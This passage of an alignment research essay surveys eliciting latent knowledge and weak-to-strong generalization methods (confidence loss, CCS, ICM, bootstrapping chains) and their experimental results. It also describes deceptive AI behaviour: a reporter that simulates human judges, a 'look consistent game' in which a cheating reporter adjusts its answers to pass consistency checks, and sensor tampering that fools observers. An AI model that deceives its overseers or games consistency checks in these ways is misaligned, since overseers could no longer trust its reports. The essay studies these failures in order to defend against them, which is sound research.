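EleutherAI tried the confidence loss on openly available models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. Their version sets the threshold at the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions and keeps α at 0.5. They trained on 25 datasets and dropped four on which supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Tests that account for the size of each difference gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The wins must have been mostly small and some of the losses comparatively large, as one would expect from a method that entrenches the student's existing predictions. EleutherAI concludes only that there is weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset.

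This is consistent with the earlier results, because Burns and colleagues saw their large gains with much wider gaps between supervisor and student. Assuming GPT-4 has around two trillion parameters, EleutherAI estimated where its own pair of models would fall on Burns and colleagues' chart and found that the effect was also small there.

They also tried two variants of the loss. One skips the hardening step, which turns the extra term into a penalty on the entropy (the uncertainty) of the student's predictions. The other trains only on questions about which the student is still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than the main version. Burns and colleagues got similar results with entropy penalties. The penalties helped linear classifiers, but they generally helped fully fine-tuned students less than the main version did, and they failed when the classes were unbalanced.

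Two other experiments in the study also rely on the student's prior. In one, the researchers used a trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The researchers note that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the task. In the other experiment, they fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's activations and discarded the 10% of weak labels that the classifiers disagreed with most. Training on the remaining labels did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

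EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the confidence loss could add little, and a weak result provides little evidence about cases where a lot of knowledge remains hidden. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* used the confidence loss throughout its experiments, which paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. The complementary knowledge it found in supervisors therefore raises some doubt about what the gains from this loss measure, as well as those from naive fine-tuning.

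### Later versions of the loss

Researchers have kept using the confidence loss, even in areas far from ELK, such as judging video quality. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) adapts the balance between the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction instead of fixing it in advance. Other researchers have tried to replace the confidence loss.

One replacement, reverse cross-entropy, swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the formula. The loss becomes −f ln f_w − (1 − f) ln(1 − f_w), which is a straight line in f. For the earlier weak label, which gave the true answer 0.4, the loss is 0.92 nats if the student is certain of the truth and 0.51 if it is certain of the falsehood. Training on that question alone therefore always drives the student toward certainty in the supervisor's answer. The outcome no longer depends on where the student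 starts, but only because the student can no longer keep a correct answer that the supervisor's label contradicts. Any improvement has to come from questions that the student can't fit separately, where fitting the correct labels in a cluster means disagreeing with a few wrong ones.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, found that reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings with GPT-2 models. Adding the confidence term helped modestly, and on their harmlessness data the combination consistently beat the usual confidence loss. They warn that reverse losses may amplify extreme noise in the labels. The reason is that reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's prediction, so a confidently wrong label gives it a steep slope in the wrong direction.

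Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give a theoretical reason to want confident students. Their bound on the student's error includes the entropy of its predictions, so less uncertainty makes improvement over the supervisor more likely, other things being equal. But a student that confidently simulates its supervisor also has low entropy. The bound accounts for this with a remainder term, which is small only if the student comes close to an average over the supervisors that could have produced it, rather than to one supervisor's quirks.

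In their experiments, the confidence loss gave lower accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy for five of six pairs of models on harmlessness data, and higher accuracy for all six pairs on helpfulness data. Most of the differences were well under one percentage point. A loss that used reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest beat the confidence loss in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

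Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, address the missing prior more directly. They train the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, using correct labels from a separate set of science questions. When the predicted probability is at least about 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, smoothed toward the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-14B as the student, the PGRs in percent were:

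| Supervisor and benchmark | Naive | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ (science) | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ (reading) | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA (commonsense) | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The PGR is negative with GPT-2 as the supervisor because the student trained with the confidence loss reached only 62.2% accuracy on BoolQ, below GPT-2's 64.9%. The gap between the models was very wide, so a wide gap is not enough for the loss to help. The naive student barely improved on GPT-2 either, which suggests that it had few correct predictions of its own on this task for the confidence term to protect. With the more accurate Qwen supervisor, the same loss nearly doubled the naive PGR. A single comparison on one benchmark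 could be a fluke, but a related loss that multiplies the student's and the supervisor's probabilities did even worse on the GPT-2 labels, with a PGR of −15.6%.

The selective method reinforces only the answers that the student probably has right, whereas the confidence loss reinforces every answer. How well this works depends on how well the model's estimate of its own knowledge carries over to new tasks. Lang and colleagues trained that estimate on science questions alone. Its AUROC was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on the two other benchmarks, but 0.48 on a set of math word problems, slightly worse than chance.

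Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, apply the same kind of estimate to the supervisor. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether its answer is right, and keep only the labels with the highest scores. They don't use the supervisor's stated or measured confidence because it is often high for wrong answers. With this method, a supervisor with 52.6% accuracy on general-knowledge questions trained a 14-billion-parameter student to 87.1%, against 87.0% for the same student trained on correct labels. Picking labels by the supervisor's confidence gave 85.7%, slightly less than the 86.0% from picking them at random. The student scored 79.4% before any training, so much of the knowledge was already easy to reach. The network also worked on new benchmarks in the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice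 questions to chess.

Both methods get their prior from correct labels on other questions. People can supply such labels only for questions they can check, so an estimate trained on them could have the problem ARC described and track what people would believe instead of what is true. If a convincing fake replaced the diamond, a model with that kind of estimate would be highly confident that it knew the answer, and training would push it to say that the diamond was safe.

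## Consistency constraints, and training students to agree with themselves

A human simulator's answers always seem right to a person who judges them one at a time, but they may be inconsistent with each other. Another of ARC's regularizers exploits this by running the predictor on many inputs and penalizing patterns across the reporter's answers that make no sense. For example, two plans might involve nearly the same actions and footage, with obvious tampering in only one. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter that describes tampering only where it is obvious may be a human simulator.

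### The strange correlation

In ARC's worked example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Over some set of plans, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of these plans have an innocent-looking property X. For instance, a plan might repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns tampering a 49% chance when X is present. People can notice X but see nothing special in it, so they still say 1%. For plans with X, the predictor assigns about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while people assign 2%.

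The human simulator reports how a person would interpret the predictor's footage. Half of the predicted videos show a safe diamond. A person watching one of them could explain it by tampering or by the diamond really being safe. These seemed equally likely beforehand, so the person gives each about 50%. The simulator therefore reports tampering with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and a safe diamond with the same probability. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

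| Given X | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The 0.5% for the simulator is ARC's figure. Strictly, it is the chance of both among the videos that look safe, but over all plans with X, the chance is about 0.25%. Either way, the simulator's answers are correlated at about −0.3, while the translator's are uncorrelated.

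A person who learned that the diamond looks safe in half of the plans with X would conclude that X helps either with tampering or with protecting the diamond. The simulator never uses this fact, because it interprets each video separately with the human's original beliefs. Developers could detect the resulting correlation by checking four things in many situations: whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. They would then count how often each of the 16 combinations of answers occurs.

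In a real vault, the two events might not be independent even for the translator, since the SmartVault may have the resources for only one of them. But the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. If people overestimate it, the simulator's answers err in the positive direction. Developers can tell which case applies by running the reporter on random inputs, and then penalize the corresponding error.

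### The "look consistent" game

To pass such checks, a bad reporter's answers on one input would have to fit its answers on others, and the reporter would have no information about which ones the developers would compare. Christiano and colleagues liken this to a result in complexity theory about provers who try to convince a weak checker. A single prover can work out the most convincing answer with a moderate amount of memory. Two provers who cannot communicate must give consistent answers without knowing what the other has been asked, and in general they can't do this even in exponential time. Similarly, a reporter might need the least computation to stay consistent if it answers honestly.

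The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that plays what ARC calls the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers will pass the checks people can apply. Such a reporter defeats the penalty if a cheating strategy exists and takes less computation than direct translation.

ARC suspects that a cheating strategy always exists. If no false set of answers could pass the consistency checks, the checks alone would determine the truth. But several explanations often fit the same facts, and people choose between them partly on other grounds, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before.

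In the diamond example, the cheating reporter starts with the human simulator's answers. It then searches for properties like X that would produce a telltale correlation, and adjusts its answers in the opposite direction without changing the predicted footage. It might report tampering and a safe diamond together in 6% of cases instead of almost never. It could even overcorrect and seem *more* consistent than the direct translator. ARC doesn't know whether this defeats consistency penalties in general.

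Most of this work depends only on the human's model, so the computation it takes stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The exception is finding out which way to adjust the answers, which depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe. The obvious way to learn this is to run the predictor on several inputs that have property X. With a huge predictor, that could easily take more computation than answering honestly.

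A model of intermediate size removes this obstacle. Suppose the human's Bayes net has size N, the predictor's has size 10^12 × N, and the reporter can use a third net of size 2N. The third net is only slightly better than the human's, but where the two disagree, the human's is probably wrong, so the reporter can use the third net to find the direction of the human's errors. Running it a thousand times would take around 2,000N of compute. If direct translation had to visit just one in a million of the predictor's nodes, it would take about 1,000,000N, or 500 times as much.

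Christiano and colleagues call their general argument "very far from watertight". They think there may well be some consistency check that gives direct translation a large computational advantage.

### Rewording the question

The closest thing to a consistency penalty in the weak-to-strong experiments was much simpler. Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase its training inputs and added a loss that penalized it for answering the original and rephrased versions differently. This did not improve performance on the language benchmarks they selected.

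ARC's check compares different situations, whereas this loss compares two descriptions of the same situation. The loss doesn't penalize a human simulator if rewording a question doesn't change people's answers. It would penalize a supervisor simulator, but only where the supervisor's answer depends on the wording. Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of questions wrong, and rewording would correct a third of these mistakes. The loss would then discourage a student from copying the errors on 10% of all questions, but not on the other 20%, where the supervisor gives the same wrong answer to both wordings.

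The training method and the proposed strategy share only an intuition, so ARC's counterexample predicts little about the result. The students may have answered both versions of a question alike from the start, or their supervisors' errors may not have depended much on wording. To separate these explanations, researchers could rephrase the questions for the supervisors and count how often their answers change.

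### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) a year before the OpenAI paper. CCS trains a linear probe on pairs of contradictory statements, relying on consistency alone and using no labels during training.

The researchers make two copies of each question and append "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. They record the model's activations at the end of both statements. From each activation they subtract the average for all statements with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes

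(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when the probe is certain that one of the statements is false, so it discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

A probe that gets every answer backward has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so researchers usually report whichever direction scores better. Choosing this way uses a little information about the correct answers.

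Without weak labels to fit, a human simulator has no initial advantage over a direct translator, as in ARC's case of error-free data. But the simulator also passes the consistency check, because people who believe a claim generally disbelieve its negation.

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features also satisfy the constraint. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, p⁺ can be 1 and p⁻ can be 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and all of them have a loss of zero.

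### Whether training finds the false feature

Farquhar and colleagues' theorem shows that a cheating strategy exists for any dataset, which fully establishes the breaker's first condition for CCS. It doesn't show that training will find such a strategy, because a linear probe can use a feature only if the model's activations represent it linearly.

Suppose a stray word appears in half of the questions. Both statements in a pair contain the word or neither does, so a probe that detected only the word would give them the same probability. Its lowest possible loss would be 0.2, with both probabilities at 0.4. To reach zero loss, the probe would need a direction in the activations that combines the word with the answer, so that "Yes" scores high when the word is present and "No" scores high when it is absent.

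Opinions already have this form. If a character in the prompt agrees with a claim, that character disagrees with its negation, so the feature reverses along with the answer, as truth does.

Farquhar and colleagues tested both kinds of feature, adding distractor words to some prompts and a simulated character's opinion to others. CCS could easily pick out the distractor or the opinion instead of the correct answer. The result with distractor words is more surprising, and suggests that models represent even some odd combinations clearly enough for a probe to find.

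The breaker's second condition, that cheating takes little computation, has to be adapted here. All linear probes on the same layer take the same amount of computation, whatever they detect, so computing time can't be used to select a probe that detects the truth. The outcome depends on which of the features that pass the check is most salient to the model.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also start from a model's own sense of which answers belong together, but they compare answers to different questions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels an entire dataset without outside help and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It searches for the labeled dataset D with the highest score

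U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D)

where

- xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its label;
- P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label when its prompt contains the other examples with their labels;
- I(D) counts logical inconsistencies, such as two different answers to a math problem both labeled as correct;
- α sets the balance between the two terms and usually starts at 50.

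The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can recognize. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, and I(D) is meant to rule this out.

No computer could try every labeling of a thousand or more questions, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
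2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
3. If this causes a logical inconsistency, it tries the consistent alternatives for the conflicting pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the changes if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it keeps them with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines during the search.

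The last step lets the search escape from a poor early labeling. The temperature starts at 10, where the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. By the thousandth step, the temperature is about 1.3 and the chance is 2%.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 models. Accuracies are in percent:

| Benchmark | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on outside labels |
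|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (checking math solutions) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca (choosing the better response) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human label per example) |

They also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one whose reward model was trained on production-quality human labels, but it was worse at math and coding.

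Mutual predictability seems to matter more than logical consistency. Removing the logical checks made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it nearly always led the search to give every example the same label. Models also learned more from ICM's labels than from correct labels that had been randomly altered to the same accuracy, perhaps because random errors don't follow any rule the model recognizes.

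In one of their tasks, a false labeling passed every logical check, but ICM's search found a much more accurate one. Five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guessed which was the man's. Their guesses never contradicted each other logically but were only 60% accurate on the test questions. ICM reached 80%, about the same as training on correct labels.

When the search started with labels that were all wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search could correct early labels later.

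These results are encouraging, but unlike ARC's predictor, the model probably had little reason to represent how its human judges think. Many common misconceptions also appear in human writing alongside their corrections, so the truth about them is not especially hidden.

ICM fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They did not tell the model about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

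### Why coherence might favor the truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a model gives to the whole set, computed by adding each answer to the prompt before scoring the next. ICM is a close variant that scores each answer given all the others, not just the earlier ones. Negated coherence is the number of bits needed to write the answers in a code based on the model's probabilities, so the most coherent set of answers has the shortest description.

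This makes ICM similar to ARC's complexity penalty, with the pretrained model determining what counts as simple. Qiu and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee on accuracy that is strongest when the model's probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. The guarantee therefore provides little assurance if the model is better at predicting what people will say than what is true.

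In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest divide evenly among four other combinations, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is not the most popular choice for either burgers or fries, but choosing it for both is the most coherent pair of answers. A coherent set can therefore consist of answers that each look less likely on their own.

The same could happen with truth and human belief. Suppose that, on 100 questions, the model gives each true label a 90% probability based on the other true labels, and gives each label a person would choose a 95% probability based on that person's other labels. The sum in ICM's score is then 100 × ln 0.90, or −10.5, for the true labels and 100 × ln 0.95, or −5.1, for the person's. If neither set contains a logical inconsistency, the person's labels score higher, and a more thorough search would be more likely to find them.

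Some evidence suggests that maximizing coherence too hard can do harm. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 math problems in light of its other answers. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. But when the model drew its revisions only from the current set of answers, some runs collapsed. Qiu and colleagues suspect that those runs converged on coherent answers that were mostly wrong. Taking half of the revisions from the original prompt made collapse less common.

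Another of their experiments supports ARC's hope that lies are harder to fit together than truths. GPT-5 solved groups of about five related math problems, either honestly or with instructions to be wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters rated the deceptive solutions as *more* likely than the honest ones when it saw each solution separately. But seeing the other solutions in a group raised the likelihood of the honest ones more than that of the deceptive ones. This difference distinguished the two kinds even though the judge couldn't follow the mathematics. However, GPT-5 had not been trained against this measure, so the experiment did not test a model optimized to look consistent.

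### What the checks leave out

| Method | What has to fit together | When a human simulator passes | Match with ARC's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase loss | Two wordings of a question | Rewording doesn't change people's minds | Same intuition |
| CCS | A claim and its negation | People don't contradict themselves | Same intuition |
| ICM | Labels on many different questions | People's beliefs are easy to predict from each other | Same mechanism |

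ICM gets the middle grade because it scores answers to different questions together, so it could in principle expose a simulator that handles each question separately. But none of the three methods tests for the error in ARC's example, which comes from combining one model's predictions with another model's interpretation.

Researchers could look for it in the vault written in Python. In some programs, a harmless-looking line would raise the chance of tampering from 1% to 49%, and the supervisor would never have learned that the line matters. A student would see the predicted measurements and give probabilities for four outcomes: tampering, a safe diamond, both or neither. Across many programs with that line, a student that simulates the supervisor should give tampering and a safe diamond an average probability of about 25% each and hardly ever predict both.

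The researchers would then penalize the negative correlation. If ARC's counterexample is right, some students should learn to remove the correlation while still failing to report most of the tampering. Giving the student access to a second model slightly better than the supervisor should make this cheating more common.

### Stress tests with competing features

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* provides the best recent evidence on whether training finds the false features that Farquhar and colleagues' theorem allows. It tested CCS and several related methods on Llama 3.1 models. Instead of ICM, it used a method that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples, uses those labels in its next prompt, and repeats. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

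One dataset consisted of political statements from a fact-checking website, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched leaning better, including those of the stand-in for ICM. The only exceptions were ensembles of many probes.

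The results were similar for comments from a news site. On the question of whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, though this time the stand-in for ICM was an exception.

The breaker's prediction therefore holds when a false feature is more salient than the truth. Such features can also occur naturally. In tests of sycophancy, researchers had to add a professor's opinion to the math problems, but the political statements already had a political leaning. Mutual predictability offers no obvious protection, since labels that follow a statement's politics are easy to predict from one another.

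The study also found failures that ARC's counterexample doesn't predict. One set of questions mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions, but all the methods without correct labels for the task were about as confident on both. The CCS loss encourages this because it penalizes fifty-fifty answers even when they are appropriate.

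Unbalanced data also caused trouble for CCS, which did significantly worse with only correct math solutions than with a balanced set. With only wrong solutions, it did at least as well as with a balanced set. This was unexpected because CCS subtracts the average activation for each ending, which should remove information about truth if every solution in the training set is wrong.

Detecting malicious computer commands was harder. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for an unrelated, very easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one. The researchers also trained probes on the CCS loss and these easy labels together, hoping the labels would exclude the wrong features. The combination beat the existing methods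 only sometimes.

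## Bootstrapping through intermediate models and strategies that improve the supervisor

Bootstrapping keeps the ordinary loss and replaces the labeler, whereas the methods discussed so far either change how training uses the weak labels or do without labels. It uses a chain of increasingly large models (M1, M2, M3, ...) instead of a single step from weak supervisor to strong student. M1 labels data for M2, the trained M2 labels new data for M3, and this continues up to the largest model.

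### Three small steps on chess puzzles

Before the weak-to-strong experiments, alignment researchers had long suggested aligning a model only slightly more capable than people, then using it to help align a more capable one. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, where naive fine-tuning had worked well across small gaps between supervisor and student but poorly across large ones.

Each run had three steps, with two intermediate model sizes between the first supervisor and the final student. Every step used 50,000 new puzzles. If M2 labeled the puzzles it had trained on, its answers would partly repeat M1's labels, so its answers to new puzzles better reflect what it has learned.

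Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with each increase in student size instead of leveling off as it had with naive fine-tuning.

Some of the large naive steps left students worse at the puzzles than the same models without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, and training on very weak labels suppressed knowledge that a simple prompt could bring out.

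In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising because naive PGR on those tasks had risen or stayed about the same as the gap widened, so they saw less reason to prefer several small steps to one large one.

### Better labels for the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues considered ways to improve the training data before turning to ARC's regularizers, which do not change the labels. In one strategy, a trusted person operates the SmartVault and tries to fool people watching the footage. The operator, rather than the observers, then labels the data.

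Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer contradicts the operator's label, so training penalizes it.

The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer. This reporter makes the best inferences it can in the human's Bayes net, which might mean checking all hundred weaknesses, so it finds number 9. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator also answers incorrectly, so no training example favors the translator. Later, the stronger AI corrupts the camera's memory using physics missing from the human's net, and even the most careful inference in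 that net can't detect the corruption.

Another strategy is to use AI assistants to extend the human's net. The assistants would help people propose hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, which Christiano and colleagues loosely call "doing science". With this help, a person could carry out and correctly label plans that nobody could have devised unaided. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate and similar methods produce assistants that report their findings honestly.

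The counterexample here is that assisted science might need far more computation to reach the knowledge that the predictor gained through gradient descent. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. Within that limit, people may never gain all of the predictor's knowledge. The bad reporter then makes the best inferences it can in the best model that people could have reached, and misses any tampering that depends on knowledge outside that model.

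In both rounds, the builder finds a better labeler and the breaker responds with a simulator of that labeler. This is partly why ARC turned to regularizers. A third data strategy, imitative generalization, fails for a different reason.

### What changes along the chain

Bootstrapping belongs with these strategies because it changes the labels but not the loss. It shares only an intuition with operator labeling. The operator knows what happened because the operator caused it, but M2 has no inside information about the puzzles it labels. A closer counterpart to operator labeling would be a supervisor with information about how each input was made, such as a programmer who labels code after hiding bugs in it.

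The match with AI assistance is closer and gets the middle grade, "same mechanism". In both methods, labels from a more capable source penalize a student that simulates the original supervisor. But AI assistance helps people understand enough to judge for themselves whether a label is correct, while bootstrapping changes only the labeler. If M2 knows more than people do, they may be unable to check the labels it gives to M3.

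This difference makes ARC's objection about efficiency less serious. The intermediate models also learned through gradient descent, so they may have learned things that assisted science could not discover with the same resources. They needn't add much computation, either. If pretraining each model took a tenth as much computation as pretraining the next, the smaller models together would add only about 11% to the computation used to pretrain the largest.

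The threat from simulation remains, however. ARC assumes that its assistants are honest, whereas M2 is a student that may itself have learned to simulate M1. On any question where it did, an M3 that simulates M2 will fit the labels perfectly and repeat M1's mistake. (In ARC's counterexample to consistency checks, it is the reporter that uses an intermediate model, to cheat.)

A chain of intermediate models should therefore beat direct transfer when each small step generalizes well, but it should not help when every model in the chain copies the remaining errors.

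### An error that passes through every step

Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate, and three larger models would reach 70%, 80% and 90% if they trained on correct labels. Let each step have a PGR of 0.6, measured from the accuracy of that step's labeler. The students' accuracies are then

- 60 + 0.6 × (70 − 60) = 66%
- 66 + 0.6 × (80 − 66) = 74.4%
- 74.4 + 0.6 × (90 − 74.4) = 83.8%

The chain's PGR is 23.8/30, or 0.79, measured from the first supervisor's performance to the largest model's ceiling. Direct transfer to the largest model would do better only if it recovered more than 79% of that gap.

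Suppose these figures apply to only 90% of the questions. On the other 10%, the supervisor makes an error that every model easily learns to copy, although each of the larger models would answer these questions correctly if trained on correct labels.

| Model | Accuracy without the shared error | Accuracy with it | Share of the model's mistakes it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 60% | 54% | 22% |
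| First student | 66% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Second student | 74.4% | 67.0% | 30% |
| Third student | 83.8% | 75.4% | 41% |

Accuracy still rises at every step, but the last student gets the same 10% of questions wrong as the first supervisor. The ceiling for the largest model is now 91%, so the chain's PGR falls to 0.58. Adding more intermediate models could raise it to at most 0.73, because a student that matched its ceiling on all the other questions would still get these wrong. Comparing the models' answers wouldn't reveal these errors, since all the models give the same answer.

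In the SmartVault, the 10% might be cases where the tampering fools everyone who watches the footage. If the first model learns from people's answers to those cases, every later model could learn the same wrong answer, that the diamond is safe.

### Which errors students inherit

The worked example also shows that Burns and colleagues' explanation for reward modeling is incomplete. Naive PGR on reward modeling was usually around 10%. If every step in the example recovered 10%, the last student would reach 65.6% accuracy and the chain's PGR would be 19%, nearly twice the 10% from a direct step. A chain should therefore still do better than a direct step even if PGR stays constant as the gap widens.

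The later steps may have recovered less than the first. A student corrects many of its supervisor's errors, so the errors it still makes are disproportionately ones it copied, and the next student may find them easy to copy too. But the missing gain would have been small. If the gap were 10 percentage points, 9 points of PGR would be less than one point of accuracy, which preliminary experiments could easily miss.

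Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze which errors are inherited by students with a simple linear structure. In their main case, the student can represent only certain patterns and fits the labels as closely as those patterns allow. When errors are average squared distances from the truth,

supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error

student's error = inherited error + missed truth

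The inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and the filtered error is the rest. The missed truth is the part of the truth that the student couldn't represent even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor only if the filtered error is larger than the missed truth. In one example, supervisors have an average squared error of 5, and the student's error is 3 if it filters out the larger part of that error and 6 if it inherits it. Error parts of 4 and 1 and a missed truth of 2 would give these figures, since the student's error would be either 1 + 2 or 4 + 2.

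In a chain of such students, an intermediate model can filter out errors that the final student would otherwise inherit. But it also filters out some of the truth, because anything M2 can't represent will be missing from the labels it gives M3. The chain helps if the intermediate models remove more error than truth. If each model can represent everything the previous one can, the chain has no effect, because M2 copies M1 exactly and M3 copies M2.

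*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that a strong model inherits its supervisor's errors when they align with the strong model's main representations. The strong model may also appear to copy other errors during fine-tuning, but these do little harm to its answers on new data. Real language models are not linear, so we can't use these theories to predict which human mistakes a large model would inherit.

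### Later chains in chess and mathematics

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran chains on chess puzzles with Qwen3 models, starting from a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters that solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. They compared ordinary weak labels with labels selected by their trust function, the small network that predicts whether the supervisor is right. The students solved the following percentages of test puzzles:

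| Training labels | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, one step | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered, chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered, one step | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The unfiltered chain helped the 4B student most. A single step had recovered about 69% of its performance gap, compared with 89% for the 8B student and 94% for the 14B student, so the larger students had less left to gain from a chain.

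Filtering made the chain much more useful, adding 4.1 points to the 14B student's one-step result. One would expect this if filtering stops some errors from passing to the next model. But the filter learns from correct labels, so it adds information that an ordinary chain doesn't have. It also changes which puzzles the student trains on. In the one-step experiment, replacing the filtered labels with the puzzles' official solutions made the 14B student slightly worse (43.6%), so the choice of puzzles probably explains most of its advantage over ordinary training on correct labels.

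In mathematics, chains in which each trained student teaches the next model did slightly worse than direct transfer. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to solve math problems. They then used it to teach larger models by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher's word-by-word probabilities serve as feedback.

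A 3B student reached 61.4% accuracy when it learned directly from the smallest teacher, but 60.4% through a 1.5B intermediate. The 14B student reached 77.7% and 76.8%, respectively. Every chain peaked below direct transfer, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. A variant that rewarded students for following how the teacher had changed during reinforcement learning showed the same pattern.

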